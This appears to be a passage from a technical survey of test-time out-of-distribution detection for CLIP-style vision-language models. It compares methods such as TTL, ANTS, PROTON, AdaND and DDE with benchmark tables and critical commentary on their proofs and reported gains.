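For each batch of 64 images, an existing detector, by default MCM, provides the provisional labels. TTL splits the scores at a threshold that it sets much as CoEvo does, and treats the lower group as outliers. It then computes the share of each image's similarity that falls on the OOD prompts $o_k$:

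$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(v,o_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k} e^{\cos(v,o_k)/\tau}}$$

At first, $p$ is 0.5 for every image because the two sets of prompts are the same. The main loss raises $p$ for suspected outliers and lowers it for suspected ID images, with extra weight on whichever group has fewer images in the batch.

A second loss deals with wrong labels. TTL splits the suspected outliers again by $p$, on the assumption that the lower group contains misjudged ID images. The loss is the average $p$ of the lower group minus that of the upper group, so lowering it pushes the two averages apart. If three suspected outliers have $p$ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is $0.4-0.85=-0.45$. Like DynProto's split, this one always produces a lower group, and near-OOD images seem the most likely to end up there.

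After each update, TTL selects text vectors of the OOD prompts for a text bank with 2,048 places. It keeps those whose nearest class name is farthest away. This rule compares text with text, which Xu and colleagues advise against, but it worked better than the alternatives that Ye and colleagues tried. FPR95 on the Four-OOD benchmark was 12.5% with this rule, 14.7% when new vectors replaced the oldest, 23.2% when TTL kept everything and 27.3% with random replacement.

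The final score is the MCM score minus a small multiple of the image's highest cosine similarity with the bank. The multiple is 0.0005 for ImageNet-1K and 0.006 for CIFAR-100. It has to be small because MCM scores are close to one divided by the number of classes. Both multiples are roughly half of that, so half would be a natural first guess for a new list of classes.

MCM alone has an FPR95 of 42.8%. Adding prompts trained with the main loss lowers it to 30.6%, and adding the second loss lowers it further to 24.6%. Replacing the second loss with the bank gives 18.4%, and using both losses and the bank gives 12.5%.

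### TTL's dependence on its first detector

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that TTL depends more on the choice of base detector than they say. They describe it as largely insensitive to that choice. The table shows AUROC in percent with ImageNet-1K as ID. FA is a detector with prompts trained on labelled ID images, and MCM-Entropy and MCM-Var are weaker variants of MCM.

| Base detector | Outliers | Alone | With TTL |
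|---|---|---|---|
| MCM-Entropy | Four-OOD | 68.6 | 58.6 |
| MCM | Near-OOD | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| MCM-Var | Four-OOD | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| FA | Near-OOD | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| MaxLogit | Four-OOD | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| MCM | Four-OOD | 90.8 | 97.3 |

TTL improves detectors that already separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs fairly well and worsens those that don't. How well a detector must separate them before TTL helps varies, however. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, TTL raised MCM from only 70.5% to 82.3%.

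For near-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, TTL needs a better base detector than MCM, and the one that worked took two hours of training on labelled ID images. A better base detector also helps on the Four-OOD benchmark, where FPR95 falls to 8.2% with NegLabel and 5.9% with FA. NegLabel needs a word list but no ID images, so it is the better option for a user who has only class names.

### ANTS: descriptions from a multimodal language model

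*ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sends suspected outliers to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images, and uses its answers as new negative text. CLIP's text encoder turns the answers into vectors, so ANTS needs no optimization.

To find suspected outliers, ANTS takes the past test images with a NegLabel score below 0.9 and keeps the lower-scoring half. The new text does not change these scores, but the cut-off for the lower half changes as more test images arrive. ANTS then makes two kinds of request.

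- It asks for a description of the image in fewer than eight words that leaves out the name of the predicted class. One answer was "A boat on water under a cloudy sky."
- It asks for five class names that look similar to both the image and its predicted class. One answer listed donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant.

The descriptions suit far-OOD images, and the look-alike names supply the close negatives that NegLabel avoids selecting. ANTS generates look-alikes only for the 8% of classes that CLIP predicts most often (80 for ImageNet). Like CLIPScope, it assumes that outliers are concentrated in those classes, so if a stream contains many real bagels, ANTS could add negatives that compete with "bagel".

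Each kind of text gives its own NegLabel-style score. If the suspected outliers have an average score of $a$ with the descriptions and $b$ with the look-alikes, the descriptions receive the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

and the look-alikes receive the rest. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, the descriptions get two thirds of the weight, because they reject the suspected outliers more firmly.

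The table shows FPR95 in percent on OpenOOD, with ImageNet-1K as ID.

| Negative text | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's words | 68.18 | 27.34 |
| Descriptions, without selecting images | 74.48 | 43.87 |
| Descriptions of suspected outliers | 73.70 | 19.22 |
| Look-alikes of all classes | 74.36 | 53.82 |
| Look-alikes of frequent classes | 63.11 | 23.44 |
| Both, equal weights | 62.05 | 21.65 |
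| Both, adaptive weights | 60.98 | 15.38 |

The language model's text performs worse than NegLabel's word list unless ANTS carefully chooses what to ask about. Even then, descriptions alone worsen near-OOD detection, presumably because a short sentence about a dog fits listed and unlisted breeds equally well. The adaptive weights matter most on far-OOD images, where equal weights do worse than descriptions alone. The gain over NegLabel on those images may be somewhat smaller than it looks, since Zhang and Zhang measured 23.7% for NegLabel on the same benchmark.

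Lengthening the descriptions improved detection up to an average of 8.4 words and worsened it beyond that. Zhu and colleagues also tried language models of different sizes. The models performed about equally well on far-OOD images, but the larger ones were better at suggesting look-alikes for near-OOD images.

### What the additional resources cost

| | InterNeg | TINS | TTL | ANTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
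| Optimized during the stream | A pseudo-word per suspected outlier | A pseudo-word per suspected outlier | The openings of the OOD prompts | Nothing |
| Labelled ID images | 16 per class | 16 per class | None with MCM | None |
| Model besides CLIP | None | None | None | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Time per image | 6.7 ms | 9.5 ms with 40 steps | 11.4 ms | 2.8 ms |
| AdaNeg in the same comparison | 5.8 ms | Not compared | 10.3 ms | 2.7 ms |

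The times are comparable only within a column. AdaNeg's time ranges from 2.7 to 10.3 milliseconds across these papers, although all three comparisons used an RTX 3090 graphics card.

Yang and colleagues measured inversion's overhead most directly, using the faster RTX 4090. As the number of gradient steps rose from 0 to 40, TINS slowed from 263 to 105 images a second and its FPR95 fell from 21.8% to 6.7%. The slowdown averages 5.7 milliseconds per image. Only suspected outliers need inversion, so if they make up one image in six, each inversion takes about 34 milliseconds, and a sudden run of outliers would slow the detector much further. Optimization also used up to 2,076 MB of additional memory.

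TTL spreads its updates over whole batches and stores only 4 MB. When Ye and colleagues stopped the updates after 1,280 images (20 batches), the time fell to 8.4 milliseconds, almost the same as for MCM, and FPR95 rose only from 12.5% to 14.2%. In a test with one kind of outlier, most of the useful learning evidently happens at the beginning, but a detector that has stopped learning can't adapt to a later change.

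ANTS has a low average time because it rarely calls the language model. A description takes 73 milliseconds but adds only 0.18 milliseconds per image on average, which implies one call for every 400 images, or about 150 descriptions in a stream of 60,000. The list has room for 10,000 negatives and starts with NegLabel's words, so many of those words may remain in use. Graphics memory is a larger burden than time, because LLaVA's seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 GB, about 65 times as much as AdaNeg's image memory for ImageNet.

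## Re-estimating the known classes from the stream

InterNeg and TINS use 16 labelled images per class to learn what the known classes look like. The stream also contains images of those classes, but without labels. AdaNeg stores some of them under the class names, mainly to balance its stored outliers. Other methods use them to build a new representation of each class, which can replace or supplement CLIP's text embedding of the class name.

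### Is a class name the centre of its class?

MCM and NegLabel represent huskies by the text vector of the word "husky". Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this vector is generally not the best centre for pictures of huskies. They first imagine that every image has its true label, and ask which class prototypes would give the lowest classification loss. The best prototype for class $y$ turns out to be a weighted sum of image vectors $z_i$:

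$$w_y^* = \mathrm{norm}\left(\sum_{i \in y}(1-\pi_{iy})\,z_i - \sum_{i \notin y}\pi_{iy}\,z_i\right)$$

Here $\pi_{iy}$ is the probability that the best prototypes assign to class $y$ for image $i$. Images of class $y$ pull its prototype towards them, and images that the model could confuse with the class push it away.

A text vector may have a component that no combination of image vectors can produce. If the remaining part has length $r$, the squared distance between the text vector and the best prototype is at least $2(1-r)$, or 0.4 when $r = 0.8$. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone cannot close this gap.

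The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion. CLIP ViT-B/16 vectors have 512 numbers, so 512 linearly independent image vectors can be combined to produce any vector, including every text vector. In that case $r = 1$ and the lower bound is zero. This seems likely with tens of thousands of images, unless CLIP's image vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. The low cosines between images and their matching texts, typically around 0.3, are better evidence that names and images lie apart. Only experiments can show whether image-based centres detect outliers better.

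### Learning prototypes from CLIP's own predictions

Hu and colleagues' method uses the text vectors of the class names and NegLabel's 10,000 negative words as its initial class and outlier prototypes, then updates them as images arrive. An image updates the class prototypes if its NegLabel score is at least 0.95, and the outlier prototypes if its score is at most 0.05. Images with scores in between update neither. This gate is static because it always uses the original NegLabel score.

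Since the true labels are missing, CLIP's class probabilities $p_y$ serve as targets. For an accepted image with vector $z$, the gradient step works out to

$$w_y \leftarrow \mathrm{norm}\left(w_y + \frac{\eta}{\kappa}(p_y-q_y)\,z\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \kappa = 0.05$$

where $q_y$ is the probability according to the current prototypes and $n$ is the number of ID images accepted so far. Suspected outliers update the outlier prototypes in the same way, with their own count.

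For the 400th accepted image, $\eta/\kappa = 0.1$. If CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "husky" and 0.1 to "malamute", while the current prototypes assign 0.6 and 0.3, the husky prototype moves by $0.03z$ towards the image and the malamute prototype moves by $0.02z$ away from it. The prototypes don't move when the two sets of probabilities agree.

The count $n$ is shared across all classes. The first accepted image can add as much as $2z$ to a prototype, twice the length of the original text vector, but the 10,000th can add at most $0.02z$. The prototype of a class that first appears late in the stream therefore stays close to its original text vector.

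The method takes gradient steps on the prototypes, so it is not training-free in the usual sense, although Hu and colleagues list it as such. The steps take little compute and leave both encoders unchanged. Excluding image encoding, the method took 107 seconds for the Four-OOD tests, compared with 193 for AdaNeg. Storing one vector per label takes about 22.5 MB, a tenth of AdaNeg's image memory.

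### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns regret, which is the total loss during the stream minus the loss of the best fixed prototypes in hindsight. For $M$ prototypes and $N$ images, it gives the bound

$$\text{regret} \leq \left(\frac{2M}{\rho}+\epsilon^2\rho\right)\sqrt{N}$$

where $\rho = 0.1$ is the initial step size and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible gradient. Dividing by $N$ shows that the average excess loss per image shrinks towards zero as the stream grows.

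The proof assumes that gradients are bounded, that the loss is convex, and that rescaling vectors to length 1 never moves them farther apart. The first two assumptions hold here, but the third does not. Two vectors of length 0.1 at right angles are 0.14 apart before rescaling and 1.41 apart afterwards. Small steps rarely produce such short vectors, so the method may still converge in practice, but the proof as written does not establish that it will.

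The bound is also very loose. For 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, its first term alone allows an excess loss of 89 per image, but the loss itself cannot exceed about 47. More importantly, the theorem bounds loss against CLIP's predictions, not the true labels. If CLIP consistently labels huskies as malamutes, the prototypes that minimize this loss will too. The theorem also doesn't cover how well the prototypes separate ID images from outliers.

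### How much the known classes contribute

Hu and colleagues also tested a version without negative words. It updates only the class prototypes, using images with confident MCM scores, so its results show the effect of adapting the ID side alone. The table gives FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark.

| Outliers | MCM | Class prototypes only | NegLabel | Class and outlier prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
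| iNaturalist | 32.20 | 7.45 | 1.91 | 0.50 |
| SUN | 38.80 | 27.80 | 20.53 | 5.00 |
| Places | 46.20 | 44.17 | 35.59 | 28.55 |
| Textures | 58.50 | 42.50 | 43.56 | 17.12 |
| Average | 43.93 | 30.48 | 25.40 | 12.79 |

Better class prototypes lower MCM's average FPR95 by 13 points, mostly through gains on three of the four datasets. On Places, FPR95 falls by only two points and AUROC drops from 90.3% to 88.6%. Class prototypes alone also do worse on average than NegLabel's fixed words.

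The full method improves on NegLabel by 12.6 points and on AdaNeg by 6.1. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, its FPR95 is 52.9%, compared with 67.5% for AdaNeg. More accurate class centres might help most with such close outliers, but the published results can't confirm this because they include no version that adapts the outlier prototypes while leaving the class prototypes fixed.

### PROTON: prototypes for medical images

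For medical images, *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) reports a type of input on which MCM fails almost completely. The experiment used FLAIR, a model trained on retinal images and text, with normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the two ID classes. The table shows AUROC in percent for three kinds of outlier.

| Outliers | MCM | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases (glaucoma and macular degeneration) | 53.9 | 62.7 |
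| Ultra-wide-field retinal images | 42.4 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary photographs from ImageNet | 76.4 | 84.5 |

Ultra-wide-field images show the same diseases as the standard images, but with a wider view and different lighting. The 42.4% result is worse than chance because the model tends to be slightly more confident about these images than about standard ones. But their image vectors lie in a different region, so Das and colleagues added a measure of distance from typical ID images.

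PROTON keeps a first-in-first-out queue of up to 100 image vectors for each class. An image enters the queue of its predicted class if its highest class probability is at least 0.7, and the average of the queue, rescaled to length 1, becomes the class prototype. Once every class has at least five images, the detector computes

$$S(v) = -\alpha\,p_{max} + (1-\alpha)\,(1-\cos_{max})$$

where $p_{max}$ is the MCM score and $\cos_{max}$ is the cosine with the nearest prototype. Unlike most scores above, a higher value here speaks for an outlier. Suppose an ordinary image has $p_{max} = 0.90$ and $\cos_{max} = 0.90$, while a wide-field image has 0.95 and 0.60. MCM would consider the wide-field image the safer of the two. With $\alpha = 0.5$, PROTON gives the ordinary image −0.40 and the wide-field image −0.275, so it correctly ranks the second as more unusual.

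The weight $\alpha$ depends on $s^2$, the variance of the MCM scores in the stream so far:

$$\alpha = 0.7 - \frac{0.4}{1+e^{-100(s^2-0.02)}}$$

A variance of 0.01 gives $\alpha = 0.59$, and a variance of 0.04 gives 0.35. PROTON therefore relies more on prototype distance when MCM's scores vary widely. Das and colleagues reason that wide-field images raise the variance. But they also show that the MCM scores of these images overlap 88% with those of ID images, and adding similar scores should barely change the variance.

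This rule still gives some improvement in the ablation. On wide-field images, prototype distance with a fixed weight of 0.5 and no gate raises AUROC from 42.4% to 57.9%. Adding the variance rule raises it to 62.7%, and then adding the gate raises it to 66.3%. However, when Das and colleagues varied the reference variance from 0.005 to 0.08, the mean AUROC stayed between 69.8% and 71.2%. For a variance of 0.03, $\alpha$ would be 0.33 at one end of that range and 0.70 at the other, so the exact weight seems to matter little.

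PROTON's gains on changed appearance were larger with other medical models. AUROC rose from 44.7% to 90.4% on chest X-rays and from 45.3% to 84.2% on tissue images. On wide-field eye images, PROTON still reaches only 66.3%. MCM with a five-level tree of medical descriptions reaches 87.7%, and adding PROTON to it gives 88.4%. Preparing those descriptions takes help from experts and ChatGPT, while PROTON needs only class names.

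These tests use only two classes at a time. With a long list of classes, requiring five images per class could be a problem, because the prototypes would never be used if even one class never appeared.

### When the stream must be both classified and filtered

The usual OOD metrics don't measure whether the detector assigns accepted images to the right class. In *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) defined a task that tests both outlier detection and classification. In this task, "zero-shot noisy test-time adaptation", the system must decide during the stream whether to reject each image, and must name the class of each image it accepts. "Noisy" refers to the outliers, not to image noise.

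ID accuracy ($Acc_S$) is the share of ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, so a husky that it would have named correctly but rejects counts as an error. Outlier accuracy ($Acc_N$) is the share of outliers it rejects. The main metric is their harmonic mean:

$$Acc_H = \frac{2\,Acc_S\,Acc_N}{Acc_S+Acc_N}$$

This requires a working threshold, which the system sets by splitting recent scores into two compact groups, as CoEvo does.

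Cao and colleagues found that ordinary adaptation often made CLIP perform worse. Tent, one of the methods they tried, updates the normalization layers of CLIP's image encoder to make its predictions more confident. With CIFAR-10 as ID, unmodified CLIP had an average $Acc_H$ of 86.5%. Tent reached 89.3% when it learned only from true ID images and 69.4% when it learned from every image. When it had to filter the stream itself, it reached 77.8%, because the outliers that passed the filter lowered the score more than the ID images raised it.

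### AdaND: train a detector and leave the classes alone

Cao and colleagues therefore froze the classifier and trained a separate detector, AdaND, a single linear layer that takes an image vector and outputs two numbers, one for ID and one for outlier. Each image's training label comes from comparing its MCM score, computed with frozen CLIP, to the moving threshold, so the detector's own mistakes do not change its later labels. The detector takes one training step per 128 images, and the system continues to use MCM's decisions for the first ten steps.

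When a stream contains no outliers, splitting the scores into two groups still labels some ID images as outliers. AdaND therefore inserts an image of random noise after every eight test images, so that the lower group contains real outliers. In a clean ImageNet stream, frozen CLIP with the moving threshold had an $Acc_S$ of 47.7%. Adding the detector alone lowered this to 37.5%, and adding the noise images as well raised it to 64.0%.

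With ImageNet as ID and the usual four outlier sets, AdaND raised average $Acc_H$ from 64.8% to 73.1%. Its $Acc_S$ rose from 53.4% to 62.2% even though the classifier stayed the same, because the detector wrongly rejected fewer ID images. Its average FPR95, the standard detection metric, was 16.0% without any negative words.

AdaND does much worse on near-OOD images. In later tests with SSB-hard, it rejected 27.2% of the outliers, while unmodified CLIP rejected 58.1%. The noise images may contribute to this. They differ so much from all photographs that the threshold may separate noise from photographs instead of known classes from unknown ones.

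### Dual distribution estimation

The later tests come from *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DDE, re-estimates the known classes to improve classification and selects new negative words to improve filtering. It takes no gradient steps.

DDE selects suspected ID images and outliers with AdaNeg's cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25. It then models each class with two Gaussian distributions of image vectors, each defined by an average and a covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around that average. DDE estimates the "inclusion" distribution from suspected ID images for which the class is CLIP's first choice, and the "exclusion" distribution from those for which it is the second. For example, an image that CLIP labels husky, with malamute second, helps describe both huskies and things easily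 mistaken for malamutes.

If $f_k^{in}$ and $f_k^{ex}$ measure how well image $v$ fits the two distributions of class $k$, the classification score is

$$\frac{\cos(v,t_k)}{\tau} + \alpha_t\left(f_k^{in}(v) - 0.5\,f_k^{ex}(v)\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ grows by 0.005 with each image until it reaches 1 after 200 images. In an ImageNet stream, the Gaussians therefore receive full weight before most of the 1,000 classes have appeared. Estimating the spread is difficult even later, because a covariance matrix for vectors of 512 numbers has over 130,000 distinct entries and ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class. DDE adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the calculation possible.

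DDE filters NegLabel's 10,000 words by ranking them with the same rule as TANL and keeping the top 500. The table shows how DDE's parts affect results, in percent, with ImageNet as ID and SUN as outliers.

| Components | $Acc_S$ | $Acc_N$ | $Acc_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 53.43 | 83.96 | 65.30 |
| Inclusion distributions | 61.87 | 88.34 | 72.77 |
| Inclusion and exclusion distributions | 62.69 | 88.90 | 73.52 |
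| Selected negative words | 55.72 | 95.99 | 70.51 |
| Both distributions and selected words | 64.14 | 95.76 | 76.82 |
| All parts, with moving threshold | 65.57 | 96.25 | 78.00 |

The class distributions mainly improve $Acc_S$, and the selected words mainly improve $Acc_N$. The exclusion distributions add less than a point, so a simpler version could leave them out. In a stream without outliers, both distributions together raise classification accuracy from 66.6% to 70.3%.

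DDE also reports an FPR95 of 9.8% on the Four-OOD benchmark, but this is weak evidence that re-estimating the known classes helps. According to the published formulas, DDE's outlier score uses only the original class names and the selected words. TANL selects words by the same rule without re-estimating the classes, and it also reaches 9.8%.

### A new appearance or a new class?

All these methods start from pseudo-labels that the frozen model assigns.

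| Method | What it estimates | Source of the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' method | One vector per class and negative label | CLIP's probabilities, for images with extreme NegLabel scores |
| PROTON | An average image vector per class | The most probable class, if its probability is at least 0.7 |
| AdaND | A linear boundary between ID images and outliers | MCM scores above or below a moving threshold |
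| DDE | Two distributions per class and a ranking of negative words | NegLabel scores, then CLIP's first and second choices |

The frozen model may be confident or uncertain about an unfamiliar-looking image of a known class, so its confidence doesn't show the gate whether the class is new. The right decision also depends on the user. A wide-field image of diabetic retinopathy is ID under Ming et al.'s definition because its class is on the list. Das et al. count it as an outlier because they want to flag images from unfamiliar devices. Hu et al. and Zhu et al. instead treat sketches of ImageNet classes as ID and want the system to accept them.

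Adaptation can help with such images. The table shows the average FPR95 (%) that Hu and colleagues report when altered versions of ImageNet replace the usual ID images.

| ID images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that mislead classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 43.23 | 35.30 | 20.99 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-S) | 27.42 | 12.76 | 10.72 |
| Artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 20.63 | 8.12 | 4.91 |

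In these tests, however, every ID image belongs to the altered set, so the detector can learn a single new appearance for all classes. A stream of ordinary photographs with a few sketches would be harder. If the gate misclassified some sketches as outliers, an outlier prototype could move towards sketches in general and cause the detector to reject more of them.

PROTON faces the opposite risk because its gate uses the same confidence that fails to distinguish wide-field images from standard ones, so many wide-field images can enter the class queues. If a clinic switched to a wide-field camera, 100 confident images per class would replace every queued image from the old camera. PROTON would then treat wide-field images as normal and might flag standard ones. DynProto, by Wu and colleagues, avoids this drift by taking its class averages from training images, but those averages therefore can't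 adjust to a new camera that the user wants to accept.

Das and colleagues propose using PROTON's two scores separately to decide what to do with an unusual image. A confident prediction for an image far from every prototype suggests a changed appearance, so staff could retake the picture. An image with an uncertain prediction could be sent to a specialist or rejected. In a test of sorting outliers into the three kinds, this approach reached an average F1 score of 0.70 (1 would be perfect). But new diseases can also receive confident predictions, as MCM's AUROC of 53.9% on them shows. An image of an unlisted disease that lies far from the prototypes could therefore get the same two scores as a known disease photographed with a new camera.

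## How much the methods gain on the same benchmarks

Most of these methods have results on the Four-OOD benchmark with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. The table shows percentages averaged over the four outlier datasets. A dash means the comparison covers only FPR95.

| Adaptation to the stream | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MCM | 43.93 | 90.82 |
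| None | NegLabel | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| None | CSP | 17.51 | 95.76 |
| No gradient steps | CLIPScope | 20.88 | 95.30 |
| No gradient steps | AdaNeg | 18.92 | 96.66 |
| No gradient steps | OODD with NegLabel | 18.79 | 96.00 |
| No gradient steps | DCAC with CSP | 14.32 | – |
| No gradient steps | CoEvo | 10.22 | 97.95 |
| No gradient steps | TANL | 9.81 | – |
| No gradient steps | DDE | 9.8 | – |
| Gradient steps | Hu and colleagues' method | 12.79 | – |
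| Gradient steps | TTL with MCM | 12.46 | 97.29 |
| Gradient steps and labelled ID images | InterNeg | 14.04 | 97.43 |
| Gradient steps and labelled ID images | TINS | 6.72 | 98.51 |
| Gradient steps and labelled ID images | TTL with FA | 5.88 | 98.76 |

The best methods without gradient steps accept about 10% of outliers, roughly 60% fewer than NegLabel. Using both labelled ID images and gradient steps lowers this to about 6%. Learned text and stored images seem to complement each other. When Ye and colleagues added an image memory like OODD's to TTL with MCM, FPR95 fell from 12.46% to 9.19%.

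The papers' advertised improvements are harder to compare because they use different scales. Zhang and Zhang report that AdaNeg reduces FPR95 by 6.48%, meaning percentage points (from NegLabel's 25.40% to 18.92%). Tang and colleagues report a 45.98% reduction for CoEvo, but this is a relative reduction, from AdaNeg's 18.92% to 10.22%, or 8.70 points. Calculated the same way, AdaNeg's improvement over NegLabel would be 25.5%. TTL's advertised gain of 12.67% is the average of two differences in points, 6.76 over AdaNeg on ImageNet-1K and 18.59 over AdaND on CIFAR-100.

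### The same method in different papers

Some papers list different results for the same earlier method, apparently because their authors reran it. The table shows average FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark.

| Method | Original result | CoEvo's paper | TTL's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 25.25 | 26.10 |
| CSP | 17.51 | 21.33 | 17.51 |
| AdaNeg | 18.92 | 17.10 | 19.22 |
| OODD with MCM | 24.8 | – | 23.64 |
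| AdaND | 16.0 | – | 24.50 |

Most of these results differ by less than two points, but CSP's differ by almost four and AdaND's by more than eight. (TTL's paper probably copied the CSP figure, since it matches the original on all four datasets.) Differences in code or test set-up are more likely causes than random variation, which explains little of these gaps. Yang and colleagues ran TINS with three random orders of the test images and measured an FPR95 of 6.80%, with a spread of only 0.09 points.

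A difference of one or two points between papers therefore means little, and CoEvo, TANL and DDE are effectively tied. The results for these three methods, and for TTL and TINS, come from each method's own developers.

### A better word list against the first memories

CSP (conjugated semantic pool) is a static method that makes negative labels such as "rusty object" by combining adjectives with broad category names. One such label can match outliers from many unrelated classes, whereas most of NegLabel's words name one specific thing.

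On average FPR95, CSP beats CLIPScope, OODD and AdaNeg without using the test stream. This weakens the case for the first memory methods, whose developers compared them with NegLabel's weaker list. But CSP leads AdaNeg by only 1.4 points, and AdaNeg has the higher AUROC. In Tang and colleagues' runs, AdaNeg was also ahead on FPR95, by 4.2 points. The ranking also depends on the encoder. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, CSP did better than AdaNeg with two transformer encoders but worse with two ResNets.

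Yang and colleagues also replaced WordNet with two other sources of words, which gave these average FPR95 values in percent:

| Source of words | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | InterNeg | TINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 25.40 | 17.51 | 18.92 | 14.04 | 6.72 |
| Part-of-Speech | 32.12 | 24.42 | 23.17 | 18.41 | 6.77 |
| Common-20K | 43.02 | 36.56 | 32.39 | 28.77 | 7.48 |

NegLabel's rate of accepting outliers is 17.6 points higher with Common-20K than with WordNet. This increase is almost three times the improvement AdaNeg gets from its memory in the standard test. AdaNeg also gets worse with Common-20K, because its fixed words control which images enter the memory and largely determine the final score. TINS hardly changes, so its learned texts seem to make up for a poor starting list.

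The quality of the starting word list also matters less once a method can adapt the words. CoEvo's FPR95 is 10.94% when it starts with CSP's labels and 10.22% with NegLabel's. Improving the word list is a sensible first step in building a detector because it adds no memory and cannot drift. AdaNeg's gain over NegLabel does not show how much its memory would help with a better list.

### Which outliers account for the gains

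The averages hide large differences between the four outlier datasets. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 |
| CSP | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 |
| AdaNeg | 0.59 | 9.50 | 34.34 | 31.27 |
| CoEvo | 0.53 | 4.42 | 23.51 | 12.42 |
| InterNeg | 0.40 | 6.78 | 27.11 | 21.85 |
| TTL with MCM | 0.42 | 7.18 | 15.86 | 26.39 |
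| TINS | 0.21 | 3.84 | 12.73 | 10.09 |

AdaNeg more than halves NegLabel's FPR95 on SUN and lowers it by 12 points on Textures. These two datasets account for 90% of AdaNeg's average improvement. NegLabel left little room for improvement on iNaturalist, and FPR95 falls by only 1.25 points on Places.

AdaNeg raises AUROC on Places from 91.64% to 94.55%. The memory evidently improves the ranking of many images, but about a third of the outliers still score above the FPR95 threshold. The small gain in FPR95 also depends on the encoder. AdaNeg accepts more Places images than NegLabel with both ResNet-50 (43.19% against 42.60%) and ViT-B/32 (36.45% against 34.94%). The later methods do much better on Places with ViT-B/16, so the difficulty of these images is not inherent to CLIP.

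AdaNeg needs only a short stream to achieve most of its gain on SUN. Zhang and Zhang tested it on mixtures of ImageNet and SUN images. It lowered NegLabel's FPR95 from 20.44% to 10.12% with 900 images and to 9.50% with 90,000. The 900 images could fill less than 1% of the memory's 110,000 slots. When all the outliers are scenes, a few stored ones already help detect the rest.

More varied outliers should be harder to learn from, and the results on OpenImage-O offer some evidence of this. AdaNeg wrongly accepts 29.81% of its images and TINS 28.68%, a difference of only 1.1 points. On Textures, TINS leads by 21 points on the Four-OOD benchmark and 11 on OpenOOD. A stored picture of woven cloth can help identify other woven cloth, but an outlier from a general photo collection may not closely resemble any stored image.

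The gains also depend on the ID classes. With Food-101, a dataset of dishes, as ID, NegLabel already accepts only 0.41% of the usual outliers. On CIFAR-100, Ye and colleagues used six outlier datasets and found a different ranking from the one on ImageNet-1K:

| Method | FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as ID | FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.77 | 73.09 |
| OODD | 23.64 | 74.24 |
| AdaNeg | 19.22 | 40.52 |
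| AdaND | 24.50 | 20.95 |
| TTL | 12.46 | 2.36 |

OODD performs much better than MCM with ImageNet-1K but slightly worse with CIFAR-100, and AdaNeg and AdaND swap ranks. A method's rank on the Four-OOD benchmark therefore does not reliably predict its rank with another list of classes, though TTL is best in both columns.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD gains

The table shows results on OpenOOD in percent, with ImageNet-1K as ID. LAPT is included as a static method with trained prompts.

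| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 75.18 | 23.73 | 94.85 |
| CSP | 73.14 | 74.88 | 21.52 | 95.87 |
| LAPT | 58.94 | 82.63 | 24.86 | 94.26 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 76.70 | 17.31 | 96.43 |
| CoEvo | 64.64 | 75.37 | 15.24 | 96.50 |
| TANL | 60.06 | – | 17.21 | – |
| ANTS | 60.98 | – | 15.38 | – |
| InterNeg | 65.43 | 82.20 | 16.96 | 96.71 |
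| TINS | 57.88 | 82.65 | 12.99 | 96.92 |

AdaNeg reduces far-OOD errors by about a quarter but barely changes near-OOD detection. Out of 1,000 near-OOD images, NegLabel wrongly accepts about 695 as in-distribution and AdaNeg about 675. CSP accepts 731, so its word list, which is better for far-OOD images, is worse for near-OOD ones.

CoEvo accepts fewer near-OOD images than AdaNeg but has a lower AUROC, only 0.19 points above NegLabel's. When it starts with CSP's labels, its AUROC is 74.65%, slightly below NegLabel's. CoEvo's large gain on the Four-OOD benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can detect near-OOD images, such as a dog of an unlisted breed.

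Information about the ID classes seems to help more with near-OOD images. A few stored examples can show what street scenes look like, but separating two similar breeds requires precise knowledge of the one that is an ID class. InterNeg and TINS, which use labelled ID images, have much higher near-OOD AUROC than AdaNeg and CoEvo. LAPT never adapts to the stream, yet it matches TINS on near-OOD AUROC and comes within about a point of it on FPR95. On far-OOD images, however, LAPT accepts almost twice as many outliers as TINS.

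Near-OOD detection can also improve without labeled images. Hu and colleagues' method, which re-estimates the classes from unlabeled test images, has the lowest near-OOD FPR95, 52.9%, though this means it still accepts more than half of these outliers.

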